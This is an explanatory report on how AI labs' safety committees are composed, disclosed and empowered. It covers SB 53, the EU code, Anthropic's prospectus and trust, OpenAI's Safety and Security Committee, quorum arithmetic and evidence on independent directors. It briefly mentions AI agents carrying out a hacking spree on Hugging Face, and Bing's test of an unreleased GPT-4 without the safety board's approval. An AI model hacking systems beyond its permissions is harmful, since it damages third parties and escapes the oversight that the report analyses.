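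Events can also fall outside these laws. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

### The European code of practice

In Europe the main document is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to say who at each level of the organisation is responsible for the most serious risks. They must also have someone oversee this work, and can give that task to a board committee or a suitable independent body, such as a council.

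The code is more specific about roles than either American law, but it does not make companies publish the names of the people who fill them. A signatory gives its framework to the Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only where the risks make that necessary, so officials may know far more about a safety body than the public does.

Companies use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Breaking it is not in itself an offence, but the Commission can fine companies for failing those duties or for giving misleading answers to its formal questions. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, far more than the American fines. The words "suitable" and "independent" are open to interpretation, but the Commission can ask who the overseers are and judge for itself whether they qualify.

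### Charters and share prospectuses

A corporate charter is the founding document that a company files with the state where it is incorporated. Changing it usually takes a shareholder vote, so a rule written there is hard to drop. But companies seldom put a safety committee in the charter, and none is publicly known to have put a committee of staff there. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which means that their charters commit them to a public purpose as well as to profit. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance the two, and shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

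The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on the company's website, though its name may suggest a legally binding document. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation.

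Securities law is the strongest source of names. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the prospectus a company must produce before first selling shares to the American public. It must give the name, age and recent career of every director and executive officer and identify the independent directors, and a majority of the board must sign it. After listing, a company's annual proxy statement must also name the members of its audit, pay and nominating committees, though most companies already name them in the prospectus.

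The makeup of Anthropic's seven-member board is easy to check. Nasdaq doesn't require most of the directors to be independent, because Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules.

These requirements apply only to people at the top of the company. The form does not require a company to name the members of a staff committee that reviews models before release. If an executive belonged to one, the prospectus would list them as an executive but would not have to mention the committee. If a company describes such a committee, the description has to be accurate. Investors who buy shares in an offering can recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving intent to deceive, and the directors who signed it can also be liable.

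Careful drafting reduces that risk. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors. The prospectus says the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body" of financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This is a rule about who serves on the trust, but "intended" makes it a statement of purpose, so an investor who found that a trustee knew nothing about any of these subjects would struggle to call the sentence false.

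Courts have been lenient towards aspirational language. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors, who complained that the company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The judges treated the code as aspirational. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it was not legally binding either. A false statement such as "Three of our nine committee members are external" would be much harder to excuse, because anyone with the membership list could check it.

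### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Several of these conditions concern OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main terms. The committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even for a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's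 board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains similar terms and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fine, so the state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's staff every quarter, where the state can ask questions that a journalist could not make OpenAI answer.

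Because the directors are named, outsiders can test the composition terms by comparing the nonprofit's list of directors with the company's. Delaware's terms call for two nonprofit directors who are not on the company's board. California's call for the chair plus "at least one current NFP director", NFP being the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the appointment fits Delaware's wording. Whether it fits California's depends on what "current" means. If it means a director who was already serving in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and someone else would have had to leave the company's board by 28 October 2026.

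Other terms are harder to check. California's agreement defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a September 2024 board document that Not For Private Gain describes as non-public. The agreement also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. The group objects that OpenAI already counts some directors as independent even though they have ties to the company through other businesses.

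An attorney general also has to want to enforce the terms. A coalition that includes a branch of the Economic Security Project has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement and examine whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. According to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI resisted when Bonta's office investigated the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with legal powers may wait months for records that would show whether a safety body did its job.

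### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook has been subject to a rule about who can serve on an oversight committee, backed by a powerful enforcer, for longer than any AI lab. In 2012 the FTC ordered the company to stop misleading users about their privacy. In 2019 the commission concluded that Facebook had broken that order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter one. The new order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. Only independent directors could join, and a separate group of independent directors would nominate them. Removing a member would take a supermajority vote, so Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled most of the shareholder votes, could not do it on his own.

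The order also requires an outside assessor to report to the committee every quarter, which gives the committee a source of information other than management. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners still voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the business model that had caused the violations.

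The order worked as far as the committee's composition was concerned. Facebook, now Meta, set up the committee and names its members in its annual proxy statement. The order's effect on privacy is much less clear. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, citing an assessor who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. Some of that conduct predated the committee. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the proceeding in court, and the commission had not ruled by the end of 2024.

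Shareholders can also sue directors personally. Facebook's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors for $8 billion over their failure to make the company obey the 2012 order, and the defendants settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025. The shareholders knew whom to sue because a listed company has to name its directors. Unnamed members of a staff committee face no comparable risk, and they usually don't owe shareholders the same duty.

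## What a quota of external members shows

The number of external members is the easiest part of a composition rule to hold a lab to. But a lab can keep a promise to have three external members even if those members never change a decision. Their influence depends on terms that a published quota usually leaves out.

### What to ask about the number

The word "external" does not specify what the members are external to. A lab could count employees of its parent company or of a dominant investor as external.

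Stock exchanges had to solve the same problem for company directors. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) summarises the independence tests that the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Among other things, directors do not count as independent if they or a close relative worked for the company in the previous three years, or if they work for a firm that does business with it. A lab that used this wording would exclude many people who would qualify if its rule only said "external".

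Readers also need to know who appoints the external members and who can remove them. A chief executive with both powers can choose agreeable outsiders and remove any who start to disagree. According to Schuett and colleagues, a special committee appointed the first members of Meta's Oversight Board, and a committee of that board now selects new ones. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the substance of the member's decisions. If terms are short, like the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a lab can avoid these requirements by not renewing a member's term. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms.

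Pay is harder to judge, because a lab that wants serious work from outsiders should pay for it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars members of a listed company's audit committee from taking consulting fees from the company but lets them accept fees as directors. Those fees can still create pressure. If a lab pays an external member $100,000 a year and the member earns $200,000 as a professor, a third of the member's income comes from the lab. Meta eases this pressure by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance.

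External members may also have no vote on the most important decisions. Meta's board lets only the members of a subcommittee vote on that subcommittee's business. A lab with the same rule could appoint three outsiders with full voting rights and still leave every decision about model releases to a subcommittee of employees.

### Three external members and a quorum of five

The example committee has six insiders and three external members, and any five of the nine make a quorum. The insiders can therefore hold a valid meeting and decide on a release without any external member present.

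There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine. The table shows how many external members a meeting of five would have if its members were chosen at random. The last column adds the condition that at least one external member attends.

| External members present | Possible meetings | Chance | Chance if the quorum must include an external member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.8% | 0% |
| One | 45 | 35.7% | 37.5% |
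| Two | 60 | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Three | 15 | 11.9% | 12.5% |

If a five-person meeting has a 4.8% chance of including no external member, the chance that this happens at least once in four quarterly meetings is about 18%.

Attendance is unlikely to be random, however, because insiders already work at the lab and external members have other jobs. If each insider came to 90% of meetings and each external member to half of them, about 11% of scheduled meetings would have a quorum but no outsider. Someone who wanted to keep the outsiders away could make this more likely by calling a meeting at short notice. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives its members at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, but the example committee's rule does not mention notice.

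The external members' voting power also depends on how many insiders attend. When all nine members attend, a decision takes five votes, so the three external members need the support of two insiders. If only three insiders attend, a decision takes four votes and the external members need the support of only one. If only two insiders attend, the external members are a majority and can block a release by themselves, though the insiders can prevent this by attending in greater numbers.

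Requiring an external member in the quorum rules out the six possible quorums made up only of insiders, but it hardly changes the balance of votes. The chance of an external majority rises from 11.9% to 12.5%, and a lone outsider can still be outvoted four to one. The main benefit is that at least one person not employed by the lab would know what the committee saw and how it voted, and could object or resign.

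Such a requirement also lets the three external members prevent a valid meeting by all staying away. They could stop a release this way if the lab needed the committee's approval. But the example committee can only block releases, so the lab could still release a model if the committee never met.

A lab could get the same guarantee by raising the quorum to seven. Since there are only six insiders, any seven members must include an outsider, and any eight must include two. But a busy committee would often fall short of seven. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction, which for a committee like this one means letting releases through.

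### What the law requires of research ethics committees

The quorum rule for American research ethics committees comes close to requiring an outsider. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects, to have at least five members. They must include at least one person whose main concerns are scientific and at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. At least one member must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member affiliated with it.

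Except in expedited reviews, the board can decide only when a majority of its members are present, including at least one nonscientist. The unaffiliated member does not have to attend. A five-member board could meet with two of the institution's scientists and a nonscientist from its own staff, and two votes would be enough to approve a study. According to UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, guidance from a medical university's IRB office, a meeting with more than half the members and a nonscientist can go ahead even without the chair.

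Klitzman (2012) notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that one person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider. If that person is the board's only nonscientist, the quorum rule, which requires a nonscientist to be present, also guarantees an outsider at every meeting. If the institution then adds a nonscientist from its own staff, the board becomes more varied but can meet without an outsider.

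The IRB rule is stricter than the example committee's in other ways. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information but may not otherwise take part in the review. Experts the board invites for advice cannot vote. A lab that copied the conflict rule would have to decide whether the rule covered employees whose shares gain value from a successful release. If it did, few of the six insiders might be able to vote.

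The regulations also require a current list of members that gives each person's name, degrees, relevant experience and any relationship with the institution, such as being a stockholder or a paid consultant. The section that requires the list does not require the institution to publish it. A lab could keep a similar list and show it to an inspector without making its members' names public.

### Who the outsiders are, and whether they speak

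Some members counted as outsiders under the IRB rule have had close ties to the board or to local research. Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB leaders, administrators and members from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009. One "community member", the usual name for an unaffiliated or nonscientific member, had been the IRB's administrator and later its chair. She stayed on as a community member while working for a small research company whose studies the same IRB reviewed. Another board's community member was a retired director of research at local institutions. Boards often found community members by word of mouth.

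Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining an IRB by a similar route. He had more than 50 years' experience as a research scientist and 25 years on IRBs, and had worked for a time at Ochsner, a medical institution in Louisiana. He joined Ochsner's IRB to represent the public after talking with his own physician, who headed the board. He could follow the science better than most laypeople, which is useful on such a board. But few readers told that a board has "one unaffiliated member" would expect that member to be a former researcher at the institution and a patient of the chair.

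External members may sit on a body without taking much part in its work. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that community members were seldom the primary reviewer, who leads discussion of a study, and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. They were much more active when they were not assigned as reviewers, and then focused on what the consent form told patients.

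That evidence comes from 17 recorded meetings at large medical research centres and interviews with 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Because Lidz and colleagues recorded meetings that community members attended, their study cannot show how often such members miss meetings, which is the figure that matters most for the quorum calculation.

Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, looked at who speaks at IRB meetings in eight leading academic medical centres. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially, and other members contributed little. It would therefore be useful to ask a lab whether an external member of its safety body ever leads the review of a model, because an outsider who only listens to employees present their own work may have a vote but contribute little to the discussion.

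Outsiders' accounts of serving on IRBs differ. Klitzman cites an earlier survey of 32 unaffiliated and nonscientist members from 11 IRBs, in which 88% had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists and 78% wanted more education. Members at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, were more positive. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports a survey of 28 nonscientist members, 89% of whom replied. Nearly three-quarters saw reviewing the consent document as their main duty. Respondents also said that they contributed actively and that colleagues listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. However, a nonscientist can be an employee of the institution, so the NIH answers are limited evidence about outsiders.

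Some evidence suggests that outsiders affect decisions. One chair told Klitzman that the board gave extra weight to community members' views on whether to postpone a study, and postponed any study with an unclear consent form. Other boards asked these members to read only the consent forms, as a formality. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 studies from around the world and found that scientists and physicians could dominate discussions, while lay members relied heavily on their opinions. It found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board most effective.

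These findings only partly apply to AI labs. Many IRB outsiders are laypeople, while a lab would probably pick external members who know about AI, biology or security and who should therefore be harder to intimidate. But even an expert depends on the lab's staff to explain an unreleased model, much as a lay member depends on scientists to explain a drug trial. IRB outsiders can at least judge the consent form on their own. A lab could give its external members similar material by sending them the raw test results before the meeting.

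### What independent directors have achieved

Company boards provide far larger samples, and the results give little support to the idea that independence works by itself. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) examined large American companies over a long period. It measured a board's independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders. A board of nine with six independent directors, two executives and one former executive, who counts as neither, would score 67% minus 22%, or 45%. Firms with more independent boards did not perform better than others. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

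A simple comparison of firms can mislead, because poor results may be a cause or an effect of a change in the board. Stock exchange rules helped with this problem by forcing some firms to add outside directors whatever their results. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this change to estimate how outside directors affect performance. Outsiders improved performance at firms where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get.

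A rough draft of the paper from 2007 gives an idea of the size of the effect, although the published estimates may differ. It covers 2,897 firms between 1996 and 2005, and measures how hard each firm was to understand from outside by how many stock analysts followed it, how far their forecasts missed and how much they disagreed. At firms that were easy to understand, a typical increase in the share of outside directors (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher. At firms that were hard to understand, the same increase went with a return 2.2 points lower. Averaged over all firms, outsiders made no difference, which may be why earlier researchers found so little.

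An AI lab with secret, unreleased models seems to be the kind of firm that is hard to understand. The research therefore suggests that a quota is more useful when external members can see test results and question staff without going through management. But return on assets is a poor measure of a safety body, because a committee that delayed a dangerous release might cut the lab's profits and still be doing its job. Evidence about whether directors stand up to the chief executive is more relevant.

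### Ties that a definition misses

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of the boards in their data were independent of the chief executive by the conventional definition, which considers financial and family ties, but only 62% were independent when social ties also counted. Boards that met the broader definition paid their chief executives significantly less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace a chief executive when performance was poor.

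Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017) later complicated this result in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*. They found higher pay where a director and the chief executive had a friend in common, but not where the two were friends themselves. Their explanation is that directors with an obvious connection are wary of causing outrage. Chief executives with either kind of tie were forced out less often, so visibility did not solve every problem. Still, if that explanation is right, publishing names may restrain members as well as inform readers. When a safety body's members are not named, outsiders cannot see even a close friendship with the chief executive.

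Money can also reach a member indirectly. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports weaker board monitoring, including excess pay for the chief executive, at companies that give to charities associated with their independent directors. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent might be a research grant or free computing time for an external member's university group. A member whose group received either could still truthfully say that the lab pays them only the committee fee.

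An outsider with no ties to the lab may still be on management's side. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. These analysts had rated the companies that appointed them "buy" or "strong buy" in 82% of their recommendations, against 56.9% in the comparison group. They were also relatively poor analysts. All of them met the regulatory definition of independence. A lab could likewise fill its three external seats with academics who have always praised its approach to safety, and readers could discover this only by looking up what those academics had written.

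When a director joined is also informative. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied the boards of about 1,500 large, medium and small listed American firms from 1996 to 2010. It called directors "co-opted" if they had joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that such directors feel some loyalty to the person who had a say in choosing them. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but only 34% were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office.

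Coles and colleagues then estimated how much a poor year for the share price raised the chance that the chief executive would be forced out. On their scale, zero means that share returns make no difference. The estimate was −1.33 for a board with an average share of co-opted directors, −0.48 for a board where about three more of every ten directors were co-opted, and −0.09 for a fully co-opted board. The usual measure of independence explained little of this. Companies rarely admit to firing their chief executives, so the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, a rough approximation. But they found similar patterns in pay and investment, and the results largely held up when they used the stock exchanges' rule change to separate cause from effect.

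The co-option measure is easy to apply to a safety body. But if a founder still runs the lab, every member joined after the chief executive, so even the best committee would count as fully co-opted. For such a lab, it is more useful to know whether the chief executive or someone else chose the members.

### How companies adapt to a quota

Companies found several ways to comply with the stock exchanges' rules without giving up much control. Some did not have to replace any directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that the new definition allowed firms to reclassify certain directors as independent even though their relationships with the company had not changed. A lab could similarly make a long-standing adviser count as external by ending the employment contract and keeping the person on the committee.

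Other firms did appoint new people, but they joined after the chief executive had taken office. Coles and colleagues point out that a rule meant to make these boards more independent therefore also increased the share of co-opted directors. *External Networking* reports that firms with powerful chief executives add more directors who have connections to them. This may be harmless, since a chief executive's contacts are an easy way to find good candidates, and a chief executive may be more open with a friendly board. But a quota is still least reassuring at firms where the chief executive is most powerful.

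A quota for some seats may also affect who gets the others. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives ended up with closer connections to their top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen at firms that added independent directors with social ties to the chief executive, which suggests that allies among the executives can replace allies on the board. On the example committee, the lab could respond to three demanding outsiders by filling the other six seats with more loyal insiders, who can outvote the outsiders at any full meeting.

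Independent members can also be too busy to provide effective oversight. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) reports that firms were less profitable when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. When most directors were independent but busy, the link between poor performance and replacing the chief executive was no stronger than on boards dominated by insiders. Companies, governments and universities all seek out the best-known AI experts, so a committee of them may well have this problem.

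### Which ties a lab can disclose without names

Much of this information does not identify anyone. The lab in the example could publish, "None of our three external members has worked for us in the past five years. One receives research funding from us. The board of directors appointed all three and only the board can remove them." Readers would learn much more from that than from "at least three external members".

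The table lists the totals a lab could publish about its external members, and what readers could look up if they had the names.

| Subject | What the lab can publish without names | What names would let an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Past employment | How many worked for the lab or its parent company, and how recently | Career histories and old staff pages |
| Money | Fees, and how many hold shares or receive grants | Funding statements in research papers; some company filings |
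| Appointment | Who chose them, who can remove them, and how many joined under the present chief executive | When each person joined, and whether the same people are still there |
| Other commitments | How many sit on three or more boards | Other organisations' lists of members |
| Friendship | How many have declared a personal tie to management | Shared schools, employers, investments and co-authors |
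| Earlier opinions | Little that readers could use | Articles, interviews and public testimony |

Everything in the middle column is still only a claim by the lab. Outsiders could check some of the terms if they also appeared in a public legal document. For example, a charter might show that only the board of directors can remove a member, but it would not show whether the directors had chosen the chief executive's friends as members.

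A lab that wants to protect its members also has to limit the detail it publishes about them. The description "a virologist who joined in 2025, advises two other AI companies and once worked for the health ministry" might fit only one person. Totals for the whole group are less likely to identify someone than a profile of each member, but with only three external members even totals can.

Friendships and earlier opinions are hard to count, because the lab would have to decide who is a friend and how much past praise is too much, and it has an incentive to be lenient. An auditor who saw the names in confidence could search for some of these ties, but would be searching alone, whereas thousands of Google's employees could examine the names on its advisory council in 2019. Friends in common are the most difficult case, because the lab may not know about them. Finding one can depend on a stranger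 who happens to know both people and sees their names.

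## Whether the body can stop a release, and who can overrule it

Even an external member with no ties to management can't stop a release if the safety body can only advise. Labs often describe such a body's role as "oversight" or "review", which could mean anything from commenting on a release to vetoing it.

### Four powers and four questions

A body that "oversees" releases may have one or more of these powers:

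- The power to advise lets the body give an opinion before the lab decides. A lab that ignores the advice breaks no rule.
- The power to delay lets the body hold a release for a fixed time or until staff finish some further work. After that the lab can go ahead.
- The power to set conditions lets the body demand changes first, such as stronger safeguards or a smaller group of users.
- The power to refuse stops the release unless someone else can override the refusal.

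In practice, a delay or a condition can have much the same effect as a refusal. A delay may hurt a lab as much as a refusal if it lets a rival release first, and a condition that nobody knows how to meet blocks the release.

For any of these powers, an outsider should ask what triggers a review, what happens if the body doesn't give a decision, who can override it, and who can abolish it or change its rules. The example committee can block "the release of a model", but it may never review a launch that the lab calls a "preview" or an "update".

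Because the example committee can only block a release, the release goes ahead if the members don't reach a decision. Suppose all nine members attend, four favour a release, four oppose it and one abstains. Neither side has the five votes it needs, so the lab can release the model. If the lab needed the committee's approval, the same vote would leave the model unreleased. Management could also prevent a decision by sending the members the test results the night before the launch.

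The chief executive can override the example committee by giving written reasons, which might take an hour. This requirement restrains the chief executive only if the reasons go to someone who can hold them to account, and the rule doesn't say who receives the reasons. In the Fortune opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that a company should identify who authorised an override and record the reasons before the release.

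Sharma notes that a lab may already have promised customers a delivery date and reserved computing capacity when its safety body asks for more time. He proposes that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the body will probably lose its power to delay launches the first time it uses it.

A breach of any of these rules is hard to detect from outside, because the public sees the same launch whether the committee approved the model, never met, or voted against it and was overruled.

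### The one-way veto of a research ethics committee

Under the federal rules for institutional review boards (IRBs), covered research can't begin until the board approves it, so silence has the same effect as a refusal. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. It can also suspend a study that departs from the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm.

Under section 46.112 of the rules, officials of the university or hospital may refuse research that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. A veto matters only when the body wants to stop something and management wants to go ahead, and in that case the IRB's decision stands. The example committee lacks this protection because the chief executive can override its block.

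A board that refuses a study must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to reply, but the same board considers the reply. If the institution abolished the board, covered research would still need another IRB's approval. The government can punish institutions that ignore the rules. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, it suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University.

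A lab could copy section 46.112 by writing, "Nobody may release a model that the committee has refused," but the lab's rule would not be backed by law. If the chief executive can rewrite the rule or replace the members before they vote, the committee can block a release only when the chief executive allows it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee began with almost the same makeup as the example committee. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company: the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five heads of research, safety and security. The other three, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, were outside directors. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which also included Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board and the committee that June.

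Four months later, OpenAI announced changes to the committee's membership and powers in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the staff members were no longer on it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

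That wording could mean either that the committee could delay a release by itself or that it needed the board to agree. If the committee judged whether the concerns had been addressed, it could have delayed a release indefinitely, but if management made that judgment, it could have ended the delay whenever it wished.

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general gave the committee the power to halt a release. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit that now houses the committee can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

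The committee's power to halt a release is much better documented than most. But Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group, and an approved release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, company leaders brief the committee on "major" releases, so the committee also depends on management to decide which releases are major and what to tell it.

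The agreements don't let Altman overrule the committee. The more plausible risk is that its members or the nonprofit's directors will be reluctant to stop a release. Many of those directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter doesn't sit on the company's board, which should make it easier for him to object.

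OpenAI can't drop the terms by itself, but it could ask the attorneys general to relax them. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who would not be surprised by such a request if the company's structure made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has strong legal power over the company's board but much less over any single release. Drawing on the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors through a special share and that its trustees choose their own successors. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when the company filed the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

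The trust has no general power to stop a model's release. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. This could take weeks, much longer than the afternoon it takes to launch a model.

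Four seats out of seven sounds like a secure majority, but one of the four comes with a condition. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the decision to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

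The founders also control the election of the other three directors, because a company owned by seven of them holds a share with 50.1% of the general vote. If employees sided with the founders over the conditional seat, the trust could freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

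Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the founders' share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't form a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would leave the trust with more influence than it has now.

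Vacancies can matter as much as voting rights. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four board seats was empty on 7 October 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, he would have decided the outcome. The statement "the trust elects a majority of the board" would have been accurate that day, but the trust's appointees couldn't have outvoted the other directors.

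#### Where the trust does have a veto

The trust has something like an IRB's power in one situation. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But Sharma reports that if they want to rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' AI, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the trustees' silence does not count as approval.

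An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had followed this rule, because applying it requires judging how heavily the case relies on that argument. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before proceeding. The rule is also in a policy rather than the charter. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on releases.

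The Wall Street Journal described the trust as able to block important decisions, in an article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic had described a more limited power in 2023, when it wrote that the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. A right to notice gives the trustees time to object but doesn't let them veto the action.

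#### Who can remove the trust

Anthropic disclosed in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The threshold would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't give the figures, so for three years outsiders couldn't look up what it would take to abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

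In a post, loops found nothing in the company's charter that lets stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such clause must be in the then-unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026, so readers can now check the clause.

They should check which shares count as well as what percentage is needed. If ending the trust took two-thirds of the general vote, the founders could block this with their 50.1%, and they would need only about a third of the remaining votes to end it themselves. If the founders' share didn't count, public shareholders could decide without them. The agreement does exclude that share from at least one calculation. To enforce its terms in court, outside shareholders must have held 10% of the votes for a year, and Sharma notes that this total excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees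 own.

A board with undisputed legal power may still fail when it uses that power. OpenAI's directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recalls that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety. Even so, trustees who wanted to stop a release by changing Anthropic's leadership might face the same resistance from employees and investors.

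### Bing in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, without the board's approval.

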